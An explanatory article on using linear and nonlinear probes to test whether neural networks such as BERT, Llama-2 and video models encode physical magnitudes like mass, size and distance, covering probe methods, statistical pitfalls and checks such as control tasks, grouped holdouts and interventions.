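# Probing neural networks for physical magnitudes such as mass, size and distance

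## Physical magnitudes, probes and world models

A physical magnitude is a measurable property of an object or event, such as mass, length, distance, depth, speed or friction. Neural networks learn from text, pictures, video or simulated experience, and usually nobody programs such quantities into them. Researchers use probes to test whether a trained network has learned them anyway. A probe is a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the numbers a network computes internally.

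In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) put nouns such as "elephant" into the sentence "The X is heavy" and ran each sentence through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They then trained a linear model, called a probe, to predict the object's weight from BERT's internal numbers, leaving BERT unchanged. BERT had learned from text alone, but text states the weights of many objects. For example, a Stanford AI Lab blog post about the work quotes a web page that puts African elephants at 5,000 to more than 14,000 pounds. If the probe predicts well for objects outside its own training set, BERT's internal numbers contain some information related to weight, learned from text of this kind. It is much harder to determine what that information is and how BERT uses it.

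### From a word to a predicted weight

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer modifies them using the lists of surrounding tokens. The list the network computes at one layer for one piece of input is called an activation. The version of BERT that Zhang and colleagues used has 12 layers, and each list has 768 numbers. In the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) examined in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, each list has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the model.

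No single number in the list need correspond to weight. A linear probe looks for a weighted sum that does:

ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of coefficients of the same length, b is a constant and ŷ is the predicted value. The coefficients w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far the activation for "elephant" lies along that direction. Researchers often fit a separate probe at every layer, because a quantity that is easy to read in the middle of a network may be hard to read near the input or the output.

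Ordinary least squares is a poor way to find w when the activations are long and the items few. With 4,096 coefficients and 1,000 animals, infinitely many choices of w will typically reproduce every training weight exactly, most of them by exploiting accidents of the sample. Ridge regression deals with this by putting a price on large coefficients. Gurnee and Tegmark stack the activations in a matrix A, one row per item, put the known values in Y, and solve

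Ŵ = arg min ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

At λ = 0 this is least squares again. As λ grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero and the probe's predictions vary less. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by cross-validation within the training set. For each candidate λ, they predict each item from a fit to all the others, and they keep the λ with the smallest errors.

The scale of the target also matters. A mouse weighs about 20 grams, a large dog 30 kilograms and an elephant perhaps 5,000. If a probe predicts raw weight, guessing 30 kilograms for the mouse is a smaller error than missing the elephant's weight by one per cent, so the heaviest things in the list almost entirely determine the fit. In base-10 logarithms of grams, the three weights are 1.3, 4.5 and 6.7, and being wrong by a factor of ten is the same size of error for every animal. Zhang and colleagues therefore had their regression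 probe predict the logarithm of the median recorded weight. Human sensitivity to magnitude is also roughly logarithmic. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) found that logarithmic distance also accounts for language models' ratings of how similar two numbers are better than the plain difference does.

The usual score for a probe of this kind is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions explain:

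R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value and ȳ the mean. Perfect predictions give 1, always guessing the mean gives 0, and a probe that does worse than the mean scores below 0. The score counts for something only on items that the probe did not train on; a quantity that a probe can predict on such items is decodable. On a log scale even a good R² can hide large errors. Suppose the weights in a test set have a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. An R² of 0.8 then leaves a typical error of about 0.67 powers of ten, a factor of nearly five, so a predicted elephant might weigh one tonne or 23.

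### Linear and nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network with a hidden layer, can read quantities that the activations do not encode linearly, but it can also compute quantities that the network has not. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) describes the standard example, OthelloGPT, a network trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. Its developers trained 64 probes, one per square, to tell from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, while nonlinear ones reached about 98 per cent accuracy. Mitchell found the nonlinear result unconvincing because a strong enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the board on its own. Neel Nanda and collaborators later relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and linear probes reached 99.5 per cent.

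A linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong target variable. This could happen if a network represents the logarithm of an object's weight and the probe has to predict the weight in kilograms.

Most work on magnitudes uses linear probes, on the reasoning that a later layer can easily extract anything a weighted sum can. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view but need much further processing before anything simple can read it off. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports a respectable opposing argument, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present at all. How much is present is a different question, and it matters less to someone who wants to know what the network has made accessible. Even linear probes can memorise, so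 researchers have devised control tasks and other checks.

### Comparisons and interventions

A static word embedding assigns each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur together. "Elephant" has the same vector in a zoo report and in a proverb. If a probe recovers weight as accurately from these vectors as from a language model's activations, its score on the activations is not evidence that the model has learned more than word co-occurrence statistics. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reruns several published analyses with static embeddings in place of activations.

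Probes only read activations, so they can't show whether a quantity affects the network's output. To test that, researchers change the activations while the network runs, which is called an intervention. Steering is an intervention that adds a multiple of a chosen direction u to the activation h, giving h + αu. If u represents weight, a positive α should make the model answer questions about an elephant as though it were heavier, and a larger α should increase the effect.

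Activation patching usually means copying activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher might insert the activations for "mouse" at one layer while the model answers a question about an elephant, then check whether the answer changes to fit a mouse. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) also uses the term for edits to activations along a single direction, which is closer to steering.

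Erasure removes the part of the activations from which a quantity can be linearly read. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for doing this while changing the activations as little as possible. A linear probe trained afterwards should do no better than a constant guess, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe may still recover the quantity.

### Four kinds of network

Text models such as BERT and Llama-2 learn about physical magnitudes indirectly, from words and numerals. Vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model, so they can also use images, but an object's size in an image depends on both its physical size and its distance from the camera. A toy elephant nearby can take up as much of the image as a real one far away.

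Video models also receive information about motion. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studies two of them, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a clip. Speed is directly visible in a clip, but mass is visible only through its effects, if at all.

Some models are trained to predict the results of actions, often in games or simulated scenes. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) gives an example from a game, using probes to test for the player's vertical position, velocity and rotation angle in a network that predicts the next state. This kind of training gives a network the best opportunity to learn about mass, because a heavy box and a light one that look alike move differently when pushed.

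### Four claims about the elephant

Researchers who write that a model "represents" weight may mean quite different things. The weakest claim is that weight is decodable. To support it, a probe must predict an elephant's weight without having been trained on elephants, and must do so better than a probe trained on something simpler, such as static word embeddings.

A stronger claim is that the network organises weight as a magnitude, with lighter and heavier things in order. Heinzerling and Inui give a strict definition of such a monotonic representation: going from the mouse to the dog means moving some distance along a single direction u, and going from the mouse to the elephant means moving further along u. No real network would meet this definition exactly, since elephants and mice differ in many other ways, so researchers test for order along a direction and ignore the other differences.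 A probe can score well without any such order. The network might only represent categories such as insects, pets and large African mammals, and the probe could assign a typical weight to each category and add them up, in which case the scale would exist only in the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the same worry about their map of places in Llama-2, where the categories would be countries. One check is a grouped holdout, which could leave all mammals out of the probe's training and test whether a probe fitted to birds, fish and furniture still puts the elephant above the dog.

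Neither result shows that the model uses weight. Belinkov points out that the probe is trained separately from the network, so its score describes the activations but not how the network produces its output. Evidence of use has to come from interventions. If the model uses weight, then moving its representation of "elephant" down the weight direction should change its answer about whether an elephant can cross a footbridge by about the right amount, while leaving its answers about the animal's colour or habitat unchanged. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from the philosopher Harding that ties use to a particular task. A model could rely on weight when it compares two animals yet ignore it when it plans how to load a truck.

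The strongest claim is that weight is part of a grounded, reusable world model, an internal model of how things are and how they change that a system can use to predict and plan. The system would have to use the same variable for the truck, the footbridge and a see-saw, and combine it with other quantities to make the right prediction in each case. The variable would also have to track mass rather than the words that usually appear with "elephant", so that a hollow papier-mâché elephant is represented as light.

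The claims are ordered by how much evidence each needs, but a stronger claim does not necessarily imply the weaker ones. Baker and colleagues, whose scheme runs from information through usable format to actual use, stress that a network can meet a later level without meeting the earlier ones. A network could use an object's weight in a form that no linear probe detects, so a failed linear probe does not show whether the network uses it.

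### What "world model" means

The idea of a world model goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives, according to Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. AI researchers have since used the term for several different things, and the survey *World Models* (2026) finds that it still has no universally accepted definition.

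In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, "world model" has a fairly precise meaning. It is a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so that the agent can plan by simulating actions before taking them. People who build video generators often use the term for a system that produces convincing footage, whether or not anyone can act in the scene. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) classifies these systems by output, with renderers producing pixels, simulators producing the state of a scene, and planners producing actions.

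Researchers who probe networks mostly use "world model" in a weaker sense. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say that a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its activations onto a simplified state of the world. The network doesn't have to predict what an action would do. They add conditions to keep the definition from being trivial. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function computes the same state directly from the input, as emergent only if the output does not already contain that state, and as causal only if some aspect of the output depends on the model. The condition on learning can fail in practice, because word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of many facts about the world.

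Other researchers judge whether a network has a world model by its behaviour. *Large Language Models* (2024) describes a network trained on directions from 12.6 million New York taxi rides. It predicted the next turn accurately, but the street map that researchers reconstructed from its outputs looked nothing like Manhattan. By this standard, the network lacked a world model, regardless of what a probe might have found.

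Two authors can therefore disagree about whether the same network has a world model and both be right. When Nanda and collaborators altered the board encoded in OthelloGPT's activations, its predicted moves changed to match, so it has a causal model of the board in roughly the sense of Li and colleagues. A later student project concluded that the network computes that board using many local rules, some of which contradict one another. Mitchell wants a world model to be abstract and to adapt to new situations, and by that standard she doubts that OthelloGPT has one. In the elephant example, a researcher who finds a direction for weight that steers a text model's answers can reasonably call it a piece of a world model, while a roboticist who needs to know what happens when the animal leans on a fence can reasonably say there is none. Accurate prediction is also not enough for Li and colleagues,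 who point out that a look-up table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe without error but would not call it a model of the game.

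## Why a high probe score can mislead

Evidence for any of the four claims about weight usually begins with a probe score, but a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with weight. Most of these reasons are ordinary statistical problems that a simple extra test detects.

### Fewer items than dimensions

If a researcher has only 26 objects of known mass and each activation has 4,096 numbers, fitting a linear probe means solving 26 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns, counting the constant b. As with the 1,000 animals earlier, an exact fit exists whatever the masses are, unless some of the activations are redundant. If the masses were shuffled so that the mouse was labelled as five tonnes, the probe would still reach an R² of 1 on those 26 objects, as it would for any of the 4 × 10²⁶ possible orderings.

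In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) had far fewer examples than dimensions, with 26 written numbers from 1 to 1,000 and activations of 4,096 dimensions. The probe's R² was 1.0 at every layer, so it couldn't be used to choose a layer. Cacioli instead checked that the activations' positions along their direction of greatest variation correlated with the logarithm of the number, and compared interventions along the probe's direction with interventions along ten random directions.

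Having more items than dimensions reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. If the labels are pure noise, ordinary least squares with d dimensions and n items still reaches an average R² of d/(n − 1) on the items it was fitted to. For 8,000 items and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.51. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used ordinary least squares to fit a probe to the birth years of people named in prompts to Llama-2-7B. When they trained it on 80 per cent of their 8,000 prompts, R² was about 0.95 on the training items and 0.62 on the rest. A ridge probe scored about 0.73 on the training items and 0.72 on the rest. The first check is therefore to score the probe on held-out items. The second is to refit it with shuffled labels, after which the held-out score should drop to zero or below.

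### Categories in place of magnitudes

Held-out items do not help if the probe has learned categories. Suppose a list contains equal numbers of insects, pets and vehicles, with mean log₁₀ masses in kilograms of −4, 1 and 3, and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each category. The overall mean is 0. The variance between categories is (16 + 1 + 9)/3 = 8.67 and the variance within them is 0.25. A probe that knows only the category, and always predicts its mean, reaches

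R² = 8.67 / (8.67 + 0.25) ≈ 0.97

The probe distinguishes only between categories, so it gives a cat and a Labrador the same weight. Its typical error is half a power of ten, or a factor of about three. R² is already so high that it would rise only to 0.99 if the probe also ordered the members of each category well, with a correlation of 0.8 between predicted and true values within each category.

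Within-group correlation measures how well a probe distinguishes items in the same category. The researcher subtracts each category's mean from the predictions and from the true values, then correlates what remains. A probe that captures only the category scores zero. *World Properties without World Models* applies this to the years in which historical figures died. A predictor given only the correct century reaches an R² of 1.00 to two decimal places. The probe on Llama-2-7B reached 0.78, but its correlation within centuries was 0.12, so the 0.78 mostly reflects how well the probe identifies the century.

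Another check is to shuffle the labels within each group and fit the probe again. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by using position alone. All 50 main probes beat controls trained on labels shuffled within positions. In the example of the three categories, a probe that used only the category would score 0.97 with either the real or the shuffled masses.

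A grouped holdout is a stricter test than a random split. A random split puts some pets in the training set and some in the test set, so a probe can score well from the category alone. Holding out all the pets leaves a probe that reads only category codes with no training data on the pet code. If the codes are equally far apart, ridge regression then predicts −0.5 for every pet, the midpoint of the other two groups, when the true mean is 1. That is an error of 1.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 30.

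R² is a poor summary for a single held-out group because it divides the squared error by the group's own variance, which is small. The category probe would score about −9 on the pets, but even a probe that ordered them perfectly would score only 0 if it placed them all half a power of ten too high. *World Properties without World Models* therefore pools the held-out predictions from all groups before computing R², and reports a median error for each group. When death years were split into five blocks and each block was held out in turn, Llama-2-7B's pooled R² was 0.19, compared with 0.78 for random splits. Some of that drop is expected even with a good timeline, since predicting the earliest and latest blocks requires extrapolating beyond the training data. A group from the middle of the range, like the pets, is a fairer test because it doesn't require this extrapolation.

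### Heavy things are usually large

A probe may also read a real magnitude that isn't the one its designer had in mind. For objects of similar shape,

log mass = log density + 3 log length + constant

Suppose that length varies across the list with a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten, and that density varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 powers of ten. Length then adds (3 × 0.5)² = 2.25 to the variance of log mass, and density adds 0.3² = 0.09. A probe that recovers only length predicts log mass with an R² of 2.25/2.34 = 0.96, and its estimates of mass are typically off by a factor of two. It would also pass the tests for categories, because length puts objects in roughly the right order both within and across groups.

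The remedy is to test the probe on objects that break the correlation. A ball 20 centimetres across weighs about 80 grams in polystyrene foam and about 47 kilograms in lead. A probe that relies only on size would predict the same weight for both. Where no such objects exist, researchers can at least estimate how much of the variation each quantity explains. For example, larger written numbers have more digits, so Cacioli compared the two. The logarithm of the number accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in distances between activations, and the digit count for 8 to 15 per cent.

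If one quantity is an exact linear function of another across all the items, no linear probe can separate them. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) included this case in their experiment in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave language models long strings of letters generated by a random process with hidden states, then probed for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. In one family of processes, these probabilities are linearly equivalent to those of the next letter, and the activations showed no additional information about the hidden states, as the mathematics requires. In the other families, the two sets of probabilities are not linearly equivalent, and the amount of additional information the probes found tracked the amount that theory predicts. With this comparison, the result is much harder to explain away than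 a high R² alone would be.

### Choices made after seeing the scores

Researchers who probe every layer often report only the best score. Llama-2-7B has 33 places to probe, counting the input embeddings. Suppose that all 33 have a true R² of 0.60 and that the random choice of test items gives each score a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors were independent, the best score would average about 0.70. Scores at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, so the actual inflation is smaller, but picking the best score still biases the result upward.

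Significance tests have the same problem. With 33 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³³, or 82 per cent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, the standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper runs a similar test on a version of BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews, and finds "significant" correlations with the reviewers' sentiment in many layers.

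*World Properties without World Models* avoids the problem by choosing the layer on a validation set taken from the training items. For the grouped holdouts, it fixes the layer in advance at 60 per cent of the network's depth because the training items included members of every group.

A probe's score also depends on how researchers prepare the data. In *CALIPER*, Mehta and Baviskar (2026) nearly doubled an untrained network's score for friction just by joining video frames end to end instead of averaging them. How researchers split the data into training and test sets can matter as much. If "elephant" is in the training set and "African elephant" is in the test set, the test partly measures memory. Balcells and colleagues first split the positions in each string of letters at random, which put neighbouring positions in both sets. They then repeated the test with contiguous blocks and with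 entirely new strings, and got similar scores except in one family of processes at some settings.

### When the probe does the work

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's score comes from its own learning. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task that randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

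A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered the control score to 80.6 but the real score only to 97.2. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, which suggests that it relied more on recognising individual words in the first.

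A control task for mass would assign each noun a random mass. It is informative when the same noun, such as "elephant", appears in different sentences in the training and test sets. When every test noun is new, memorised masses don't help and any probe's control score should be near zero, so splitting the data by object already serves much of the control task's purpose.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give a word like "love" the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb, which makes them an artificial exercise in memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that the control score is due to the probe alone. This objection is reasonable because a random tag depends on which word is present, and a network may make that very easy to read from its activations. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect a probe's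 score, but not proof that the score is misleading. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count rises if the probe has to be complicated, so it reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

A different baseline keeps the probe and replaces the network. The researcher randomises the network's weights, repeats the whole analysis, and does this B times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a test with

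p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

so 20 random networks are enough to reach p < 0.05. With 100 of them, no layer of the trained BERT was significantly better than random networks at supporting a probe for sentiment, although every layer clearly beat guessing. A random network still passes on some information about which words are present, and "terrible" is a clue in any review.

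Researchers can also randomise part of a network. The paper does this with Pythia-160m, a small language model, keeping the trained word embeddings and randomising the layers above them. A probe for the coordinates of places has an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings and about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers score higher than the random ones, and in the last layers the difference is far too large to be chance. This difference is what training those layers contributed, and it is much smaller than the probe's full score on the trained network.

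For pictures and video, raw pixels are another useful baseline. If a bright box of constant size slides across a dark background, you can multiply each pixel's brightness by its column number and add the results to get a total proportional to the box's horizontal position. This sum is a linear probe applied directly to the pixels, without a network.

### Decodable but unused

Even a high score that passes all these checks shows only what the activations contain, not whether the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a grammatical property by erasing it. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's final activations, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could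 still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

A probe on BERT was 85 per cent accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, against 59 per cent for guessing. Erasing that information left BERT's word prediction at 94 per cent accuracy. Erasing coarse parts of speech, which a probe read with 92 per cent accuracy, cut word prediction to 62 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90. Across six properties, a small sample, the probe's accuracy showed no correlation with the damage done by erasure. BERT might still have used the phrase information in earlier layers, and erasing it did lower accuracy by about a point when the words to be predicted were masked, as they are in BERT's training.

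Belinkov reviews mixed evidence on whether models use the information that probes find. In one study, researchers used a probe to alter a language model's activations and improved its handling of grammatical agreement, so that probe had found something the model used. In another, researchers trained models on data in which a property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from those models, since a network can retain information simply because nothing in training removes it.

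Emneby and colleagues show how the fitting method itself can produce a direction that the network ignores. Split the activations into uncorrelated components. The probe's weight on a component is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, n is the number of items and λ is the ridge penalty. A component unrelated to birth year will still have a chance covariance of about σ/√n with a target of variance 1. For 8,000 items and λ = 0, its weight is then about 0.01 if σ is 1, and about 1.1 if σ is 0.01. Least squares leans hardest on the components that vary least. With λ = 10,000, the weight on the quiet component falls to about 0.0001.

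To test the directions, they replaced the part of one person's activation that lay along the probe's direction with the same part of another person's. With the least-squares direction, the decade that Llama-2-7B predicted moved no closer to the second person's. With a ridge direction, the squared error fell by about half. In Llama-2-7B, there were already signs of the problem in the held-out scores, but this is not always the case. In a small transformer trained on an artificial process, the least-squares probe predicted new items ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, yet intervening along its direction still had practically no effect. One caveat to the ridge result is that they chose λ by how well the intervention worked.

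Interventions need baselines as well. One family of methods learns a map between a network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm, changes the variables through the map, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that sufficiently complex nonlinear maps pass this test almost perfectly even on models that cannot do the task. With linear maps, success rose and fell with the model's ability. Baselines also matter for methods that use no labelled target, such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many mostly inactive features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) finds that automatic ratings of how interpretable these features are can be high even for networks with random weights. An intervention on a network's representation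 of an object's weight is therefore more convincing if it is simple and the same procedure fails on an untrained network.

### When a linear probe fails

A low score can mislead too. Suppose a video network encodes horizontal velocity perfectly, as a number that is positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion. If each speed occurs equally often in both directions, velocity and speed have zero covariance. The best linear prediction of speed from velocity is then the average speed, and R² is 0. Yet a later layer could recover the exact speed by dropping the sign.

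Elazar and colleagues assumed that a network cannot use a property that a probe reads no better than chance. The velocity example shows that this is too strong for linear probes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a milder mismatch in image models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations between images strongly affected the answer. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the same positions, but swapping the activations had no effect. A researcher relying only on probes would have looked for the counting mechanism in the wrong layer.

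### Pitfalls and checks

| Pitfall | Check |
|---|---|
| More activation dimensions than items | Score held-out items; refit with shuffled labels |
| The probe reads the category | Within-group correlation; labels shuffled within groups; grouped holdout |
| The probe reads a correlated quantity | Test items that break the correlation, such as foam and lead balls of equal size |
| Best of many layers | Choose the layer on validation items or in advance; correct for the number of tests |
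| Arbitrary averaging or splitting | Report the choice and try others; keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split |
| The probe memorises | Control task and selectivity; a smaller probe; a split by object |
| The input already gives the answer | Raw-input and untrained-network baselines |
| Decodable but unused | Erase or change the quantity; compare with random directions |
| An intervention that succeeds too easily | Run it on an untrained network; prefer linear maps |
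| A linear probe fails | Transform the target; try other layers and a small nonlinear probe; intervene |

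## Weight and size of named objects in language models

People rarely write down obvious facts, such as that a house is bigger than the person who lives in it. This reporting bias is a good reason to doubt that a model could learn sizes and weights from text. In *Verb Physics*, Forbes and Choi (2017) looked for the missing information in verbs. "Tyler entered his house" implies that the house is larger than Tyler, and "x threw y" usually implies that x is both larger and heavier than y.

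### Comparing pairs of objects

Forbes and Choi collected 3,656 pairs of objects that often occur together in text, and crowd workers judged which of the two was bigger, heavier, stronger, more rigid or faster. Their system linked each pair, such as a person and a basketball, to the verb patterns in which it occurs. If people throw basketballs in the text, the system's estimate of how x and y compare in "x threw y" should also hold for people and basketballs. Starting from the answers for 5 per cent of the pairs and 20 per cent of the verb patterns, the system got 75 per cent of the test pairs right for size and 76 per cent for weight. Always giving the most common answer scored 51 and 55 per cent.

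A simple classifier given only the static embeddings of the two nouns, in effect a linear probe on word statistics, scored 71 for size and 67 for weight. It achieved most of the gain over guessing for size and more than half for weight.

These scores are weak evidence of how well models compare unfamiliar objects. Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019) found in *How Large Are Lions?* that 96 per cent of the test examples contained an object that also appeared in the training data. When they split the data again without this overlap, the accuracy of the best model of the time fell from 76 to 71 per cent. Some questions also had no sensible answer, such as whether a friend is stronger than a bed. They told new annotators to reject such comparisons, and only about two-fifths of the data remained.

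Verb Physics was not built to separate weight from size either. Forbes and Choi noticed that the two usually go together and gave their system an optional link that pushed its answers about weight and size towards agreement.

### Counting measurements on the web

Elazar and colleagues built a data set of actual quantities, called Distributions over Quantities. Their program searched billions of English web pages for measurements such as "70 kg", converted them to standard units and counted the words that appeared nearby. It skipped sentences containing "not" and similar words. The result for "dog" is a histogram of the weights mentioned near that word. More than 350,000 combinations of a word and a type of quantity have over 1,000 mentions each.

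A measurement near an object's name does not always describe the object. The masses collected for alfalfa were in tonnes because people write about harvests, and the lengths for "bat" included those of animals and sports equipment, and probably distances that bats flew. Human raters judged the median to have the right order of magnitude for 79 per cent of lengths but only 61 per cent of masses. Later researchers used these counts as the correct answers for their probes, so part of any probe's error on mass is error in the labels.

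The counts are also a useful baseline. Comparing two medians, without a neural network, gave the right answer for 77 to 80 per cent of the cleaned Verb Physics test pairs. On a separate set of 486 size comparisons, the best version reached 88 per cent.

### Projecting words onto a line from small to large

A different method needs no training examples. It appeared in a preprint, *Semantic projection* (2018), and Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, published the full results. They subtracted the static embedding of "small" from that of "large", which gives a line running from small to large, and measured how far along the line each noun lies:

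size score of x = x · (large − small) / ‖large − small‖

Dividing by the length of the line only changes the scale. Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of 300, with "small" at (1, 2) and "large" at (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. "Mouse" at (2, 1) scores (3 × 2 + 4 × 1)/5 = 2. "Horse" at (6, 3) and "tiger" at (2, 6) both score 6, and "elephant" at (4, 7) scores 8. In the plane, the horse is closer to the mouse (4.5) than to the tiger (5), because positions also reflect other differences between the animals. Projection ignores those differences, so the horse and the tiger get the same score.

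In the real experiment, Grand and colleagues averaged nine such lines for size, each running from "small", "little" or "tiny" to "large", "big" or "huge". They used GloVe static embeddings trained on about 42 billion words of web text. They tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size or cities by cost, and had 25 people rate the items for each. The median correlation between the scores and the ratings was 0.47. The scores and ratings put a median of 65 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. Size scores matched the ratings well for animals and mythological creatures.

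The method does more than recognise whales as huge and mice as tiny. Removing the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 combinations with significant results lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, but it also lowered the raters' agreement with one another. Both ends of the line were necessary, since projecting onto the "large" words or the "small" words alone gave a median correlation of only 0.06.

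This is better evidence of an ordered magnitude than most probe scores. All the comparisons are within one category, so telling animals from vehicles cannot raise the correlations, and the method fits no coefficients to the ratings, so it cannot overfit them. Differences between smaller groups, such as insects and other animals, could still raise the correlations. The evidence also concerns only word statistics. When Grand and colleagues tried BERT, the median correlation was 0.42, no better than GloVe's.

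They also found that the lines for different properties were nearly at right angles on average, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.095. That average covers 17 properties, including wealth and religiosity, so the lines for size and weight could still point in similar directions.

The results also depend on which words define the line. Li (2025), in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*, ranked nouns by how alive they seem, using a line from the average object to the average animal at every layer of BERT and GPT-2. Animals ranked above humans at every layer of BERT. Human raters often rank them this way too, but a line that points towards the average animal favours animals from the start. A line from "small" to "large" has less of this problem because neither word names an object.

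### Probing for a distribution of weights

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on language models, using the web counts as the correct answers. They used the sentences "The X is heavy" for mass, "The X is big" for length and "The X is expensive" for price. They chose "big" because the lengths in the data may be heights or widths. Other wordings, such as "The X is small", gave very similar results, so the probes were not getting the answer from the adjective.

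A second probe, trained alongside the regression probe for the median, predicted what share of the mentions fell into each of 12 powers of ten. This probe suits words with several meanings. A crane can be a bird or a machine, for example, so the median of all the weights near "crane" may describe neither.

They compared BERT with ELMo, which also processes context, and with word2vec, which uses static embeddings. The simplest baseline predicted the average histogram of the training set for every object. The first five columns of scores below are for the probe that predicts a distribution. Accuracy is the percentage of objects for which it predicted the right power of ten. "Distance" is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the predicted histogram into the true one. A lower distance is better, and a miss by one power of ten adds less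 to it than a miss by five. The last column is for the regression probe on the cleaned Verb Physics pairs.

| Input to the probe | Mass, accuracy | Mass, distance | Length, accuracy | Length, distance | Animal mass, accuracy | Verb Physics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average histogram) | 15 | 0.076 | 24 | 0.077 | 30 | – |
| word2vec | 26 | 0.082 | 30 | 0.079 | 33 | 74 |
| ELMo | 36 | 0.061 | 43 | 0.055 | 43 | 72 |
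| BERT | 33 | 0.062 | 42 | 0.056 | 41 | 71 |
| NumBERT | 32 | 0.057 | 40 | 0.052 | 42 | 76 |

An accuracy of 33 per cent for mass is better than it looks, because someone who knew the true histogram for every object and drew a guess from it would be right only 54 per cent of the time. BERT's accuracy is a little under halfway from the baseline to that ceiling, and word2vec's is a little over a quarter of the way. The regression probes did much worse. The one for BERT found the right power of ten for 22 per cent of masses and 24 per cent of lengths, and the result for length is no better than the baseline.

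On these figures, BERT's activations contain more information about mass than static embeddings do. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because many of the objects are phrases. When word2vec had no entry for a phrase, Zhang and colleagues averaged the vectors of its words. BERT read the whole phrase in order, which may explain some of its advantage.

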